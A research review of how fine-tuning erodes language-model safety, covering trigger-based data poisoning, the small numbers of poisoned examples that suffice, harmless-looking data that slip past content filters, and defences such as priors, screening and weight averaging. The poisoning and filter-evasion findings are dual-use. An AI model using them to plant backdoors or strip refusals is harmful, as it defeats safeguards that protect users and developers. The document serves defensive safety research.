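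How often models complied with harmful requests containing the trigger depended mainly on the number of harmful training examples. A hundredfold increase in clean data had almost no effect. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and still refused all harmful requests without it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. When the trigger was meant to make the model answer in German, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share needed fell from between 5% and 9% of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% of the largest. Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results, in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log N, where N is the dataset size. Taken literally, with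 natural logarithms, this means that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires about a quarter more poisoned examples. They warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

The result extends to pretraining, where 250 documents made models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

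This agrees with the calculation above, since the number of passes and the batch size stayed fixed while N grew. The calculation is less accurate for changes in the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, a 4.5-fold increase, while the formula predicts a sixteenfold one. The formula assumes small steps, so it ignores the possibility that large steps overshoot.

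### What the trigger changes

The refusals in these datasets do not contradict the harmful examples, because a model can refuse normally and comply when the trigger appears. The experiment therefore supports the count prediction for behaviour that the clean data don't cover, but it is much weaker evidence about datasets that pair the same requests with both refusals and compliance.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals. When neither set contained a trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 23.0% of requests, down from 91.8% without the refusals. When only the harmful examples contained a trigger, it gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% of those without it. The refusals thus offset the harmful examples much more when both used the same kind of prompt.

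The refusals also lowered the harmful-answer rate more than the toy model predicts. With a prior weight of 25, it predicts rates of 87%, 64% and 39% after adding 10, 50 and 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples. The measured rates were 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0%. Each refusal may have a larger effect because it resembles what the aligned model already does, but the refusals and harmful examples also came from different collections, which could contribute to the gap. Either way, the count prediction needs a correction, because the result depends on the number of harmful examples relative to the prior and any opposing examples, and not on the number of neutral examples.

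The order of the data matters, unlike in Bayesian updating, so even neutral examples have some effect. When Souly and colleagues put the triggered examples and their matching refusals first and the harmless ones afterwards, the attack's success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples. In the toy model, harmless data could never have restored those refusals. When the harmful block came last, 100 examples were enough for the attack to work but 20 were not, although 20 had worked when the block came first. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

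*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* reports a milder effect of example order, without triggers. An ordinary safety-trained model had an average attack success rate of 44.5% when harmful examples followed the mathematics problems and 30.2% when they preceded them. Predictions based on the number of harmful examples therefore hold best when those examples are scattered through the data, which is also the realistic case for poisoning.

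### Raising the harmful share under different defences

A moderately strong prior should lose influence gradually as harmful examples accumulate. Lu and colleagues proposed holding the model's internal state fixed on a few harmful requests. They varied the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data for several defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives harmful scores in percent. Each of the four methods averaged between 93.9% and 95.3% task accuracy.

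| Harmful share of the data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Lisa | 26.3 | 28.6 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| Token-wise constraint | 15.8 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 33.6 |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Plain fine-tuning did nearly all its damage with 5% harmful data, so its row shows only that the prior weight was far below the smallest amount tested. Lisa, which pulls the weights toward a recent safer version, and the constraint on the first tokens behave more like priors of moderate strength. Their harmful scores roughly doubled with six times as much harmful data, without a sudden jump. This favours the gradual decline of a Gaussian prior over the collapse of a heavy-tailed one, although these results would not show a threshold below 5%.

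The flat row for Safety Bottleneck Regularization suggests that it seems to act more like a constraint than a prior, since more data does not weaken a constraint. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports a similarly flat result for a method that makes safety an explicit constraint on training. On Qwen-3.5-4B, harm under this method stayed about the same as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%. On sentiment and news classification, it was the safest method at every share and lost only a few points of accuracy.

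School mathematics was harder, and no method combined high accuracy with low harm. SafeLoRA and AsFT, which restrict how fine-tuning can change the weights, were as safe as the aligned model only because they failed to learn the task, with accuracy near 15%. Shrinkage theory predicts this conflict between accuracy and safety for a prior that strongly resists harmful data but cannot distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

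Removing harmful examples before fine-tuning avoids the conflict between the data and the safety prior, if the screening is accurate. *GradShield* (2026) screens the user's examples against a threshold. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 90% of them harmful, two rounds of its threshold search cut the attack success rate from 97% to 25%. Even if the screen had caught 95% of the 900 harmful examples, 45 would have remained, more than Qi and colleagues needed to overturn safety.

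Most of these experiments probably kept the dataset size fixed, and *GradShield* certainly did. At a fixed size, the number of harmful examples and their share of the dataset rise together, so the results show how defences respond to more harmful data but not whether the number or the share explains the effect.

### Elasticity

More alignment training should slow the loss of safety, according to the shrinkage account. Ji and colleagues argue that it can do the opposite. In their compression theorem, D1 is the large pretraining dataset, D2 the much smaller alignment dataset and D3 a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data. Let γ1 and γ2 measure how badly the model compresses D1 and D2, with l = |D3|/|D2| and k = |D1|/|D2|. If l is much less than 1 and k much greater than 1, then as D3 grows both γ1 and γ2 rise, and

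dγ2/dl = Θ(k × dγ1/dl).

The symbol Θ means "equal up to constant factors". If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

The theorem compares two rates of change without giving the size of either, so it does not show that ten examples can overturn refusals. It also assumes that the model has been fitted to the three datasets jointly, so their order has no effect, but the poisoning experiments show that order matters. Ji and colleagues name a different assumption, about how probability is spread over possible answers, as the main theoretical limitation.

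To test for rebound, researchers trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B, on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more safe training started with higher safety scores, but their scores fell faster over the first unsafe examples and ended lower, after the decline levelled off. The early fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

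Shrinkage is consistent with the faster fall, but the crossing is harder to explain. If two models differed only in their log-odds of refusing, training with small steps could never reverse their order, because once they became equal they would behave identically. More safe training must therefore have changed something else in the network. Perhaps the safe and unsafe conversations came from the same collection, so a model trained on 10,000 safe examples had already learned the format and could learn unsafe content in it more quickly. Testing with harmful data in an unfamiliar format would help distinguish this explanation from elasticity.

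In the *LoX* experiments, by contrast, the model with more alignment data kept more of its safety after training on mathematics. Both results are possible if plain fine-tuning ignores the width of the prior, as the formula for n0 suggests. In that case, extra alignment makes the model safer at the start but does not reliably slow the loss of safety. It is predicted to slow that loss only when fine-tuning includes a penalty that carries over the weight of the alignment data, and none of these experiments used one.

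### Is pretraining the stronger prior?

Ji and colleagues would argue that the prior is pretraining rather than alignment. In their view, alignment is a thin update to the pretrained model, and harmful fine-tuning lets the model return toward its pretrained behavior. To support this, they saved checkpoints during ordinary fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. However, some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss also depends on how predictable each checkpoint's answers are.

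Simple counting does not support the reply either. Suppose pretraining leaves the log-odds of refusal at −2, 10,000 alignment examples pull toward +5, and the aligned model ends at +4. Pretraining then counts for only about 1,700 examples on this question, since with more weight it would have kept the log-odds below +4. If pretraining and alignment together formed the prior, it would take more than 11,000 harmful examples to bring refusal down to 50%, but Llama needed ten. Giving pretraining more weight does not rescue the reply, because that would also have reduced the effect of alignment.

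Harmful fine-tuning does not simply return a model to its pretrained state. Yang and colleagues found that harmful weight changes were almost perpendicular to those made by safety training. In later work on shallow alignment, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B gave more harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning (88.9%) than the base version did (68.6%). However, the base version's rate may be lower partly because base models follow instructions badly and so may fail to answer.

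Other behaviours that models learn in fine-tuning, including bad ones, are just as easy to overturn as safety. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 models to switch into German, then trained them on examples of the correct behaviour. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%.

The stage at which a model learns to be safe seems to matter. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, put safety training into pretraining. They split 100 billion tokens of web text into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted a short label after each, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to produce these labels during pretraining, and later training used the same format. A comparison model was trained on the labels only after pretraining.

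Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Under harmful fine-tuning, the comparison model quickly stopped checking itself, while the model that had practised self-checking throughout pretraining continued to do it. That model also recognized 91% of unsafe answers, against 80% for the comparison model. This supports Ji and colleagues' claim that behaviour learned from more training data is harder to remove, and it suggests that developers can make safe behaviour more durable by training models on more of it.

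Cleaning the pretraining data would be a simpler way to change the prior, but it may not be enough. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and removed every text that directly answered a question about how to cause a given harm. After safety training and then harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of such questions, because it could work backwards from the side effects it had learned. Adding verdicts reduced this to 2.2%. Removing all mention of harmful effects also worked, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

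### Who controls the prior

The pretraining result depended on two measures taken by the model's provider. Li and colleagues assumed a closed service that mixed about 30 of its own examples into every user's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Removing both measures raised the attack success rate from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Most of the protection against harmful data therefore came from the provider's measures, even though the model had been trained for safety throughout pretraining.

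Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), warned that fine-tuning services make the risks of closed models more like those of open ones. The provider can offset part of this added risk because the user supplies only the data. It can add a start-point or KL penalty, mix refusals into the data, or average the fine-tuned weights with θ0 before anyone uses the model. It also sets the learning rate and limits the number of passes over the data. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a defence applied during training recovered 63% to 83% of the refusal probability that harmful fine-tuning had removed from five code-writing models.

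A prior has an advantage over screening because it does not require the provider to recognize harmful data. In 2023, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful requests. GPT-4 flagged all 100, but it flagged none of the ten examples used separately to teach the obedient persona. Testing the finished model can also fail, since the model with the trigger looked almost safe on ordinary requests. A penalty or weight averaging restrains hidden behaviour along with everything else, but whether it restrains a trigger enough is an open question. The provider also has to choose a strength that still lets honest customers learn their tasks.

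Someone who holds the weights can leave all of this out. They also choose the batch size B, the learning rate η and the number of passes E in the formula n0 = B/(ηhE), so the developer controls only h, which measures how strongly each harmful example weakens refusal. Several methods try to reduce h before release. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* introduces PATCHER, which repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning run and trains the model to refuse even after the resulting weight change is added. After an attack with 200 harmful examples, 18.2% of AdvBench requests succeeded against PATCHER, compared with 56.0% against ordinary safety training. But a different learning rate raised the average success rate against PATCHER across three tests from 21% to 64%.

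Two earlier methods of this kind, Vaccine and Booster, train the aligned model to tolerate disturbances. They did slightly better than plain fine-tuning in Lu and colleagues' tests, but worse than no defence at every share of harmful data in *Beyond Average Safety*.

An open release includes θ0, so a user who wants to keep the refusals can average the fine-tuned weights with θ0 or penalize distance from θ0 during training. Both steps are optional, so they don't stop a user who wants to remove the refusals.

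## Fine-tuning on harmless data: why safety can fall without contrary evidence

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, although shrinkage theory predicts that data with no evidence about safety will leave them intact, however much of it a user adds. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that one pass over Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They suggested that the models had forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness had worked against it, but did not test either idea.

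How much safety falls depends heavily on the kind of data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each of seven aligned models with LoRA three times on each dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. The median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22, 22 and 15 percentage points. School mathematics and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, roughly as the theory predicts, but mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in their random seed could differ by up to 26 points.

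Recent work offers three explanations: harmless data may contain evidence against refusing after all, refusals may depend on a few very sensitive directions in the weights, or training may go on too long.

### Harmless examples that reverse a refusal

Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests, for instance because they are worded like harmful ones. Fine-tuning on helpful answers to such requests teaches the model to answer them instead of refusing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Safety Offset Learning* whether this change carries over to harmful requests. They built datasets of harmless requests that aligned models tended to refuse, paired them with harmless answers, and fine-tuned three models of 3 to 8 billion weights on them.

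All three models complied with harmful requests clearly more often on each of three safety tests, though the increase was smaller than after training on openly harmful data. An automatic content filter flagged none of the examples, so a provider that screens only for harmful content would have accepted them.

The change carried over only under two conditions. First, the aligned model had to refuse the training requests often enough that fine-tuning reversed a substantial tendency. Second, the requests could not share a superficial feature that distinguished them from others, or the model could learn to answer only requests with that feature. At similar initial refusal rates, later compliance differed by an order of magnitude depending on whether the requests shared such a feature.

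Both conditions make sense in Bayesian terms. If the same general tendency to refuse governs both harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious, answers to the harmless ones are evidence about that tendency. A shortcut gives those answers a second explanation, so they are weaker evidence about the general tendency.

The study also supports the prediction that the number of contrary examples matters more than their share. When Wang and colleagues replaced reversing examples with ordinary ones, keeping the dataset the same size, most of the harm disappeared well before half had been replaced. When they kept all the reversing examples and added up to twice as many ordinary ones, models usually still complied with most harmful requests, though their answers became less harmful. The comparison is not exact because the two experiments used different ordinary data.

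Everyday datasets may contain enough of these examples to matter. The aligned Llama-3.1-8B refused 3% of 200 instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca. At that rate, the 1,600 Alpaca examples in each of Cao and colleagues' runs would include about 48 reversed refusals. The content filter also flagged 0.6% of the cleaned data, or about ten examples in 1,600. Ten openly harmful examples were enough to undo the safety alignment of Llama-2-7B-Chat, although that took five passes over the data. Some of the refusals may have nothing to do with safety, for example when a model says it cannot browse the internet, and some of the flags may be false alarms, but Alpaca may still contain more evidence about safety than it appears to.

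A result from Wang and colleagues counts against this explanation. They fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples from the cleaned Alpaca, a sample that should include about 30 reversed refusals, and safety barely changed. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 1.13 on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. In Cao and colleagues' runs on instruction data, the same model complied with at least a third of harmful requests. The cleaning of Alpaca can't fully explain the conflict, because Dolly and Code-Alpaca reduced safety by a similar amount. Differences in training settings or in how the two groups judged answers seem more likely causes.

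Wang and colleagues also found that, over whole weight matrices, training on reversed refusals moved the weights in much the same direction as ordinary harmless training (cosine similarity 0.62). In the 5% of weights where the two runs differed most, the similarity was −0.06, and the changes from reversed refusals looked slightly more like those from harmful training. But selecting the weights where two runs differ most makes the runs look dissimilar by itself, so this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

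### A few sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* explains how safety could fall even if no training example reverses a refusal. It measures safety as the average log probability that a model gives to ideal answers on a set of safety prompts. If the aligned model reproduces the ideal answers perfectly, the loss of safety equals the average KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models on those prompts. For a small weight change Δ = θ − θ0,

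safety loss ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information on the safety prompts. Real models are not perfectly aligned, but the paper extends its main results to weaker conditions.

Let v_j be the eigenvectors of F and λ_j its eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. The loss is then

½ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σ λ_j (v_jᵀΔ)².

If the first d eigenvalues are large and the rest are nearly zero, only movement along the corresponding d directions does much damage. This is the *low-rank* form of the loss. Suppose 100 directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, only about one part in 80 million of the squared movement would fall in those 100 directions, so the damage would probably be small.

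Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, however, and an update that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions may not stay that way. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at θ0 and H the curvature of that loss. After training with small steps for a time t,

Δ(t) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms in t³ and higher.

The first term is movement in a straight line. The second appears because the gradient changes as the weights move. If g has no component along the sensitive directions but Hg does, movement along them grows as t². The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

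A toy task with two weights, a and s, shows how this happens. Both weights start at 0, safety depends only on s, and the task loss is

½(a − 1)² + ½as + ½s².

At the start, the gradient is −1 for a and 0 for s, so checking the first update would reveal no threat to safety. But as a grows, the term ½as means that pushing s below zero reduces the training loss. Early in training, s is about −t²/4, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. Training ends at a = 4/3 and s = −2/3.

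The curvature of the task loss is constant in this example, and the path bends because the loss couples the two weights. The task data contain nothing about refusals, but they carry information about s, a weight that refusals depend on. The prediction about uninformative data therefore holds only if the data carry no information about the relevant weights, which is hard to judge by reading the examples.

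The paper uses this argument to derive a lower bound on the safety loss early in training. Let γ be the size of Hg in the sensitive directions, with each direction weighted by the square root of its eigenvalue in F. If the first gradient has almost no component in those directions, the loss is at least about γ²t⁴/8. (The paper gives the bound as proportional to λγ²t⁴, where λ is the smallest of the large eigenvalues, but its formal definition of γ already includes the eigenvalue weighting.) If the first gradient has a sizeable component there, the loss grows as t² from the start, which is faster early in training. The paper calls the decline inevitable under its conditions, but whether real tasks meet them depends on γ. The paper does not measure γ and says that calculating it would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

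### Does the overlap predict the damage?

The experiments test a simpler quantity, the *overlap score*, which is ΔᵀFΔ calculated for each weight matrix after a random projection to 4,096 dimensions. When estimated from 100 safe answers, F has eigenvalues that fall off steeply. This supports the low-rank form, but F could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues anyway if each answer contributed one gradient.

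They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, with LoRA and with all weights trainable. The table gives the average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests.

| Fine-tuning data | All weights, Qwen3-1.7B | All weights, Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
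| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful data | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With all weights trainable, the overlap score was high for openly harmful data and for the bad financial and medical advice, and low for the three ordinary datasets. The selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the bad advice, but their score was not clearly higher than those of the ordinary datasets. A previous study's method had picked these examples because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. The paper attributes the unexpected score to noise from the random projection or to the variety of topics in Alpaca.

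This exception matters a lot because, of the datasets in the group that have harmful effects, only the selected Alpaca set has harmless content. The score identified the data with harmful content but missed the case the theory was meant to explain. It also seems to understate the damage that fine-tuning on mathematics did to Qwen, which reached 3.42 despite the low overlap reported for ordinary data.

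With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The paper suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. The team scored only finished models, so the experiments do not test the fourth-power law, which describes how safety falls over time. The score requires the final weight change, so a user can calculate it before running a safety test but not before fine-tuning.

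### What the geometry implies for the prior

If ½ΔᵀFΔ is even roughly right, we have reason to prefer a prior whose precision is proportional to F over one with the same width in every direction.

In the two-weight task, a penalty of 4.5s², which applies only to the safety weight, keeps 79% of the task improvement and leaves 0.6% of the safety damage. For the same task improvement, an ordinary start-point penalty leaves 13% of the damage, and weight interpolation leaves 29%. A penalty on s also still works as the training path curves, whereas removing the safety component from the first gradient would have no effect because that component is zero.

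Some experimental support comes from Kim and colleagues, who protected Llama-2-7B's safety better by freezing a tenth of its weights in safety-based coordinates than by freezing half in the ordinary ones. They built the new coordinates, each of which can mix many weights, from the network's internal activations on harmful prompts with refusals, then froze those with the largest gradients on the same kind of data. As a prior, their method has zero width in the frozen directions and unlimited width in the others.

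A Fisher matrix measured at θ0 may still poorly predict how much safety a model will lose. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced the largest safety eigenvalues by about two orders of magnitude in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Such a drop is expected when a model becomes nearly certain of its refusals, because the gradients then almost vanish. Yet these models still complied with 60% to 86% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, although the quadratic formula would have suggested that they were unusually robust. Fine-tuning also made the last layer's output matrix 11.2 times as sharp for safety, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. A larger penalty can correct the overall scale of a prior based on F, but it can't correct for changes in shape during training.

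### Training for too long

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that much of the damage occurs after the model has learned its task. They studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained mostly on harmful data, either insecure code or reckless medical advice. They also trained each model on secure code, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure-code version did significantly worse than the secure-code version on 240 sentence-completion prompts.

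Of the 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both runs on insecure code, and each had more than 200 billion weights. In the seven runs in which models became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference in misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the runs. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps, before misalignment appeared. Choosing checkpoints this way can somewhat overstate how much a model learns before it becomes misaligned, because a real difference may not be statistically significant.

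OpenAI's service does not provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead. At 0.03 times the original rate, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance and 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared.

Both results fit the view of early stopping as shrinkage, with the model learning the task along directions where the loss curves sharply and misalignment spreading later along flatter ones. If task performance and misalignment had both approached their final values exponentially, as in a quadratic problem, the GPT-4o figures would imply that the loss curved about 14 times as sharply along the task directions as along the misalignment directions. This estimate is rough, because scores do not change in proportion to the weights.

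Early stopping failed when the task was closer to the misbehaviour. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned before completing 90% of the fall in training loss. Among the 11 models that had a safe checkpoint, the last one came at 39% of the fall on average. Here the task and the misalignment seem to depend on the same sharp directions.

The secure-code runs are the relevant test of whether harmless training reduces refusals. GPT-4o refused 99.0% of harmful requests both before and after that training, and the version trained on insecure code still refused 98.1%. Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals are therefore different problems, at least in GPT-4o, and a fix for one may not fix the other.

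When harmless data weaken refusals, much of the damage comes early. In Cao and colleagues' runs, compliance rose 22 points over 200 steps, including 9 points in the first 25 steps. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, 25 updates raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rate was no higher, at 71.2%. Their LoRA runs look more like overtraining, with a rate of 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

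Perhaps training was too aggressive rather than too long. The run on 100 examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a large drop for 25 updates. Kim, Kwak and colleagues also prevented much of the harm from fine-tuning on Dolly by changing the learning rate and batch size. Qwen2.5-7B fits this explanation less well, because its MMLU score fell by less than five points while its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

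### Harmfulness stays readable while refusals fade

A model may stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. To test these explanations, Cao and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of internal activations, to separate the two kinds of request in each aligned model. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to all 138 fine-tuned versions.

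At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before. The gap between harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread within each group, was 97% to 113% of its original size, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts the first word of its answer, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original gap, compared with 87% for the others. The requests that a model complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

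The result is weaker on requests from other collections, where models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Also, a probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

Guo and colleagues tried to establish cause by replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with the aligned model's at the point where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words, and they conclude that the final layer controls the switch from refusal to compliance. But those activations almost completely determine the scores for the next word, so replacing them would have a similar effect wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Cao and colleagues found that the models with weakened refusals began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network,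 which makes it unlikely that only the last layer changed.

Refusals return easily, which is better evidence that little was lost. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the model's answer with an apology also helped, without any retraining, but this is weaker evidence because even a base model without safety training usually continues a refusal once someone has started it.

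Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, compared the losses of aligned and fine-tuned models on individual harmful texts. The losses had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of text. They infer that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour largely in place but shifts it to less influential regions of the weights. However, a correlation does not change if the loss on every text shifts by the same amount, so a model that had become uniformly more likely to produce harmful text would still have a correlation of 1.

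These findings are encouraging for weight averaging. If the fine-tuned model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, averaging only has to restore enough of the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. If fine-tuning had erased that distinction, refusal would depend entirely on how much of the aligned model the average kept.

Cao and colleagues' measurements allow a rough guess at how much interpolation would restore refusals. On a scale where the aligned model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered had a median position of 0.39 just before the answer, while those they still refused were at 0.62. If positions change linearly with α, the fine-tuned model's share of the average, and the answered requests started near 1, an α of about 0.6 would move them to where refusals were still common.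 Nobody has tested this, and the probe's position may accompany refusal without causing it. Still, the estimate is consistent with Farn and colleagues' finding that interpolation restored most of LLaMA's refusals after harmless fine-tuning.

Averaging is also a blunt way to repair a narrow fault. Bach and colleagues instead update the fine-tuned weights by a step proportional to

H⁻¹∇L_harm,

where L_harm is the loss on harmful text and H here is the curvature of the loss on task examples. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step large where the task is flat and small where it is sharp. This makes harmful text less probable at little cost to the task, and they report fewer harmful responses with task performance maintained. Unlike averaging, the method requires harmful examples as well as task data.

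### How well each explanation fits

Reversed refusals best explain why general instruction data damage safety more than mathematics or exam questions, which an aligned model would rarely refuse. Wang and colleagues also changed the proposed cause directly, and safety changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But reversed refusals cannot explain all of the damage. At the 3% rate, 100 Alpaca examples would contain about three of them. When Guo and colleagues chose 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, full fine-tuning still produced attack success rates of 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Fine-tuning on mathematics also badly weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-1.7B.

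The geometric account could cover these cases, since any task might share weights with refusals, but for now that flexibility is also a weakness. Without a measurement of γ, the account cannot predict why mathematics damages one model and spares another, and its overlap score missed the most relevant harmless dataset. The case for a prior shaped by safety curvature is stronger than the case for the fourth-power law because it requires only that some directions matter much more than others.

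Under either account, training length and learning rate affect how far the weights move. They can explain why the same data are harmless in one study and damaging in another, but not why Alpaca and mathematics data affect safety so differently under identical settings. Lowering the learning rate is still the easiest precaution, and it requires no safety data.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the first two explanations. Researchers could remove from Alpaca every example that the aligned model refuses, then fine-tune on the rest with Cao and colleagues' settings and the same number of examples. If refusals persisted, the original data did contain evidence about safety, and the shrinkage prediction would still hold. If refusals still declined, the cause would more probably be weights that the task and refusals share, and reading the training data more carefully would not reveal the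 danger.
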